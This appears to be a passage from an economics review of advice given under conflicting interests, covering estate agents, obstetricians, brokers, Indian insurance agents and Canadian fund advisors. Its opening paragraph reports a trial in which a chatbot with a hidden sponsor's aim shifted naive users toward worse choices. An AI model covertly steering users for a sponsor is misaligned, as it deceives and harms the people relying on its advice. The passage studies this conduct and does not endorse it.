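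Unlike the learners in the cheap talk experiments, these people weren't told the chatbot's goal. They were closer to Inderst and Ottaviani's naive customers, who assume that advice is unbiased. The trial varied only whether the chatbot had a hidden aim, not how strong that aim was, so it can't show whether a chatbot that gives a sponsor's interests a little weight does a little harm or nearly as much as one that serves only the sponsor. A count of harmful shifts also doesn't measure the learner's loss, because a shift to a slightly worse product counts the same as a shift to a ruinous one.

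## What field data show about advisors with conflicting interests

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe how far an advisor's goal is from a client's, so they compare cases in which the gap differs but the advisor's knowledge doesn't, such as an estate agent's sales of clients' homes and of his own. These studies find that clients lose money or have unnecessary operations when advisors earn more that way. But a large study of Canadian fund advisors found that the advisors made the same costly choices with their own savings, so a gap in goals can't explain most of their clients' poor returns.

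### What experts choose for themselves

A client's poor result can have several causes. If a saver ends up in an expensive fund, her advisor may have earned more by selling it, he may have wrongly thought it was good, or she may have asked for it. Comparing people with and without advisors can't separate these causes, and the two groups may differ in other ways. An advisor's choices for himself are a better benchmark, because he makes them with the same knowledge but no conflict of interest.

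Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that homes owned by estate agents sold for 3.7% more than other homes with similar recorded features and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

The agent's pay explains why he might hurry a client. Suppose he keeps 1.5% of the sale price. On a $300,000 home, an extra 3.7% is $11,100, but his share is only about $167. To get it, he has to keep marketing the home for another week and a half. If the home is his own, he keeps all $11,100. He has a reason to tell a client that an early offer is as good as she will get, and to turn down the same offer on his own home.

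The client's true loss may be less than 3.7%, because a quick sale is worth something to her. Agents may also be more patient sellers than most people, or their homes may be better in ways the data don't record. The comparison also can't separate bad advice from lack of effort, since an agent may work harder to sell his own home.

*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compares births to mothers who were physicians with births to comparable mothers who were not. The two groups differ mainly in medical knowledge, so the study tests whether a doctor's financial incentives have less effect on patients who can judge the advice. In birth records from California and Texas, physicians were about 10% less likely to have a C-section than comparable mothers. If 30 of every 100 other mothers had the operation, about 27 of every 100 physicians would. A quarter of the difference arose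 because physicians chose different hospitals or obstetricians. In this example, the remaining difference is a little over two operations per 100 births.

An obstetrician might treat a colleague differently for reasons unrelated to money. Johnson and Rehavi therefore also looked at hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations, which insure the patients they treat and so have less to gain from extra operations. They found that financial incentives had a large effect on the C-section rate of mothers who were not physicians but little effect on the rate of those who were. The physician mothers also had better health outcomes, which suggests that the other mothers had too many operations rather than that the physicians had too few.

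### Two bonds that differ only in what they pay

Financial products are usually hard to compare because an expensive fund may have a feature its buyers want. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, avoided this problem by studying pairs of bonds that were identical except that one paid investors more. Brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the worse bond.

Reverse convertible bonds pay a fixed rate of interest but may repay the investor in shares if a particular share price falls too far. On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two of these, both one-year bonds linked to Microsoft's share price. If that price ever closed below $22.68, an investor in either bond would get 35.27 Microsoft shares instead of cash for each $1,000 invested. The bonds sold at the same price, but one paid 11.25% interest and the other 9%. JPMorgan paid brokers 2.15% for selling the better bond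 and 3.09% for selling the worse one. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse one.

An investor who put $10,000 into the worse bond gave up $225 in interest. Her broker earned an extra $94, and the bank kept the remaining $131. Her loss was more than twice her broker's gain.

In a 2014 version of the study, Egan found more than 100 bonds in such pairs issued in the United States between 2008 and 2012. Choosing the better bond would have raised an investor's risk-adjusted return by 1.6 percentage points on average. Brokers, however, earned 1.12 percentage points more for selling the worse one. When both were available, investors bought 16% more of the worse bond.

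Egan concludes that brokers steered investors toward the worse bond. Mistaken beliefs about markets can't explain why a broker would recommend it, because 9% is less than 11.25% whatever happens to Microsoft's shares. The better bond hadn't sold out, since banks issued as many bonds as customers ordered. Many investors probably didn't know it existed, but if they had come across bonds at random and some had kept looking, the better bond would have sold more.

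The broker's incentive caused only part of the harm. Using a model fitted to these data, Egan estimates that brokers who shared their customers' goals would raise returns by 0.8 percentage points, or $80 on a $10,000 investment. Customers would still have to search for a good bond, which costs the average customer about $207 in time and delay on a $10,000 investment. In the model, brokers can also offer worse bonds to customers who find searching harder, so the same commission costs those customers more.

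In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, retirement products whose value depends on the investments they hold. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities. The study found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. If brokers alone decided what to sell, and the study measured both interests in the same units of money, this would correspond to a weight λ of about ¼ on the client in Ottaviani's formula. But clients also have a say, so the ratio doesn't show how much brokers themselves care about their clients.

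A further test came in April 2015, when the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary rule that would have required brokers to put clients' interests first when advising on retirement accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, while sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion. Egan and colleagues found that sales also became more sensitive to expenses.

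The department didn't issue the final rule until April 2016, and a court threw it out in 2018. The prospect of a stricter duty was apparently enough to change what brokers sold. But these figures don't show how much clients gained. Some may have bought cheaper annuities and others none. For some people, even an expensive annuity may be better than nothing.

### Testers who pose as clients

Sales records rarely show what a client needed or what her advisor told her. In an audit study, trained testers visit advisors with a prepared story, so the researchers know what good advice would be. But the researchers don't learn how real clients respond to the advice or how much money those clients lose.

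In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had testers show advisors different portfolios. Some reflected mistakes that make money for advisors, such as buying whatever has recently gone up. Others went against the advisors' interests, such as one made up of very cheap index funds, which track a market. Advisors failed to correct the testers' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for advisors. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge more to try to beat the market, even to testers who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios.

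This is consistent with a conflict of interest, but an advisor who sincerely believed in active management would give the same advice. A tester can show that the advice is bad without showing why the advisor gave it.

The result of an audit also depends on what the researchers count as good advice. In a study for the European Commission, researchers sent testers on 1,200 visits in 27 countries and judged almost 60% of the recommendations unsuitable. But they treated any recommendation to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, a standard most economists would reject.

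Life insurance in India offers a clearer standard for judging advice. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. In Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, testers asked insurance agents which kind to buy. A term policy plus a savings account could give a customer over six times as much value as a whole life policy. Yet in 60 pilot visits, testers who needed term insurance got the right recommendation only 9% of the time. In later visits, agents recommended clearly inferior products between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on what the testers said.

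The agents' pay gave them a strong reason to do so. At one seller, the maximum first-year commission was 35% of the premium for whole life policies and 25% for term policies. Whole life premiums are also much higher for the same cover. If a term policy costs 2,500 rupees a year and a whole life policy costs 25,000, an agent could earn 625 rupees from selling the term policy and 8,750, or 14 times as much, from selling the whole life policy.

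In one experiment, Anagol and colleagues varied both what the tester needed and what he mistakenly thought he needed. Agents responded as much to his beliefs as to his needs, even when correcting him would have earned them a higher commission. An agent earns nothing if the customer walks away, so he may prefer a smaller commission that he is more likely to get. Suppose he would earn 150 on the right product and 100 on the one the customer asks for. If contradicting the customer cuts the chance of a sale from 90% to 50%, the agent expects to earn 75 by correcting him and 90 by agreeing with him.

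From July 2010, agents had to disclose their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. They became much less likely to recommend those policies and instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. In the laboratory, advisors responded to disclosure by exaggerating more, but these agents could avoid disclosure by recommending a different product.

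The 2013 version of the study also reports that agents gave better advice if the tester mentioned having already spoken to another agent, and worse advice if the tester seemed to know little about insurance. In the published version, Anagol and colleagues add that agents seem to focus on maximizing the premiums customers pay.

### Advisors who follow their own bad advice

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared what financial advisors bought for themselves with what they recommended to clients. Unlike the estate agents, these advisors treated themselves no better. The data came from two Canadian firms and covered 3,276 advisors and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisors earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first. The 2018 version, by Linnainmaa and colleagues, gives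 these figures:

| | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Share invested in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Annual charges of the funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by past year's return | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Annual turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Annual return relative to benchmarks, after all fees and rebates | −3.2% | −3.0% |

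The advisors bought expensive funds that had recently done well, and they traded even more than their clients. Their returns were slightly better than their clients' but would have been worse without the commissions they collected on their own purchases.

Clients were also following their advisors, and hadn't simply chosen advisors who thought as they did. When an advisor died, retired or left the industry, most of his clients moved to the same new advisor. Before the move, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by her future advisor, and that share more than quadrupled afterwards.

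Linnainmaa and colleagues found evidence that advisors don't buy expensive funds themselves just to convince clients that the funds are good. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if he chose to show it. More than 400 advisors stopped advising during the study, and most kept a portfolio at their old firm. They continued to buy funds that were just as expensive for their type, although they no longer had clients to convince. Advisors would also have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more if they had held exact copies of their clients' portfolios. An advisor who bought bad funds only for show would have had no reason to buy even worse ones that his clients didn't hold.

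Most of the clients' shortfall of about three percentage points a year is therefore not a loss in the sense used for the models of advice, because a client with all her advisor's knowledge and beliefs would have bought much the same funds. Her poor returns are more like the errors of Ottaviani's advisor with an unreliable signal.

A rule that aligns advisors' goals with their clients' can't recover money that clients lose through advisors' honest mistakes. In 2015, the US Council of Economic Advisers concluded that ending conflicted advice would raise the returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. But advisors like those in the Canadian study would give much the same advice after such a reform. Clients' returns also depend heavily on which advisor's beliefs they rely on. Clients whose advisors were in the top tenth for returns on their own investments earned 1.6 percentage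 points a year more than clients whose advisors were in the bottom tenth.

Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out conflicts of interest. Some advisors, and advisors in other firms or countries, may behave differently from the average. An earlier version of their paper, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reports that advisors sometimes made trades that served only themselves, although differences in beliefs explained most of the variation in the advisors' pay.

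Commissions could also cause bad advice even if every advisor is sincere, by affecting who stays in the job. Someone who believes in index funds earns little from selling them and may choose another career, while someone who believes in expensive funds can make a living. The Canadian data fit this explanation in one respect, because future advisors were already buying recent winners before they had any clients, so the job hadn't taught them to do it. The two firms barely screened advisors beyond checking their licences, but differences in earnings may still have affected who became an advisor and who stayed.

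Studies of other experts' own choices also give different results depending on what the experts know. Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015), cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that pharmacists and chefs are less likely than other shoppers to buy well-known brands when a cheaper equivalent is available. In contrast, Dvorak (2015) found that consultants typically design similar retirement plans for their clients and their own employees. If experts choose the same thing for themselves, a conflict of interest is less likely to explain their advice, but the advice may still be poor.

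### Do larger payments cause larger losses?

If brokers knew about every product and cared only about their own pay, they would sell whichever product paid them most, and a customer's loss would jump as soon as the worse product paid slightly more. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, where the advisor dislikes giving bad advice, the harm grows with the square of the commission, so a small commission does very little harm.

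Egan's bonds don't follow the first pattern exactly. If investors bought 16% more of the worse bonds than of the better ones, the worse bonds made up about 54% of the total, so many brokers must have sold the better bond despite its lower fee. The size of the fee doesn't predict the result for each pair either. JPMorgan's worse bond paid brokers 0.94 points more than the better one, less than the average difference of 1.12, but it made up over 90% of the pair's sales.

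A gradual change in the market can also hide sudden changes by individual brokers. Suppose 100 brokers each sell the worse bond only if the extra fee exceeds a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 percentage points. Then 25 brokers sell the worse bond when the extra fee is half a point, and 50 do when it is one point. Customers' average loss rises in proportion to the fee, although each customer loses either nothing or the full difference between the bonds. The annuity market may have responded this way, but in reverse. The proposed fiduciary rule made expensive products less attractive to sell, and their sales fell by about half rather than to zero.

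Higher fees can also hurt customers without influencing advice. When a bank issues a reverse convertible, the investor in effect sells the bank insurance against a fall in the share price, and the bank uses the value of that insurance to pay both the investor's interest and the broker's fee. A higher fee can therefore leave less for the investor, even if her broker is honest. Egan finds that bonds with higher fees generally pay investors less, so the link between fees and losses includes both this direct cost and the effect of steering.

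A larger commission might reduce the loss to an estate agent's client, because the agent would have more reason to wait for a better offer. If a $300,000 home sells for 3.7% more, an agent who keeps 3% of the price gains $333, instead of $167 at 1.5%. But the client would pay an extra $4,500 in commission, and the agent would still receive only a small fraction of the $11,100 he would gain if he owned the home.
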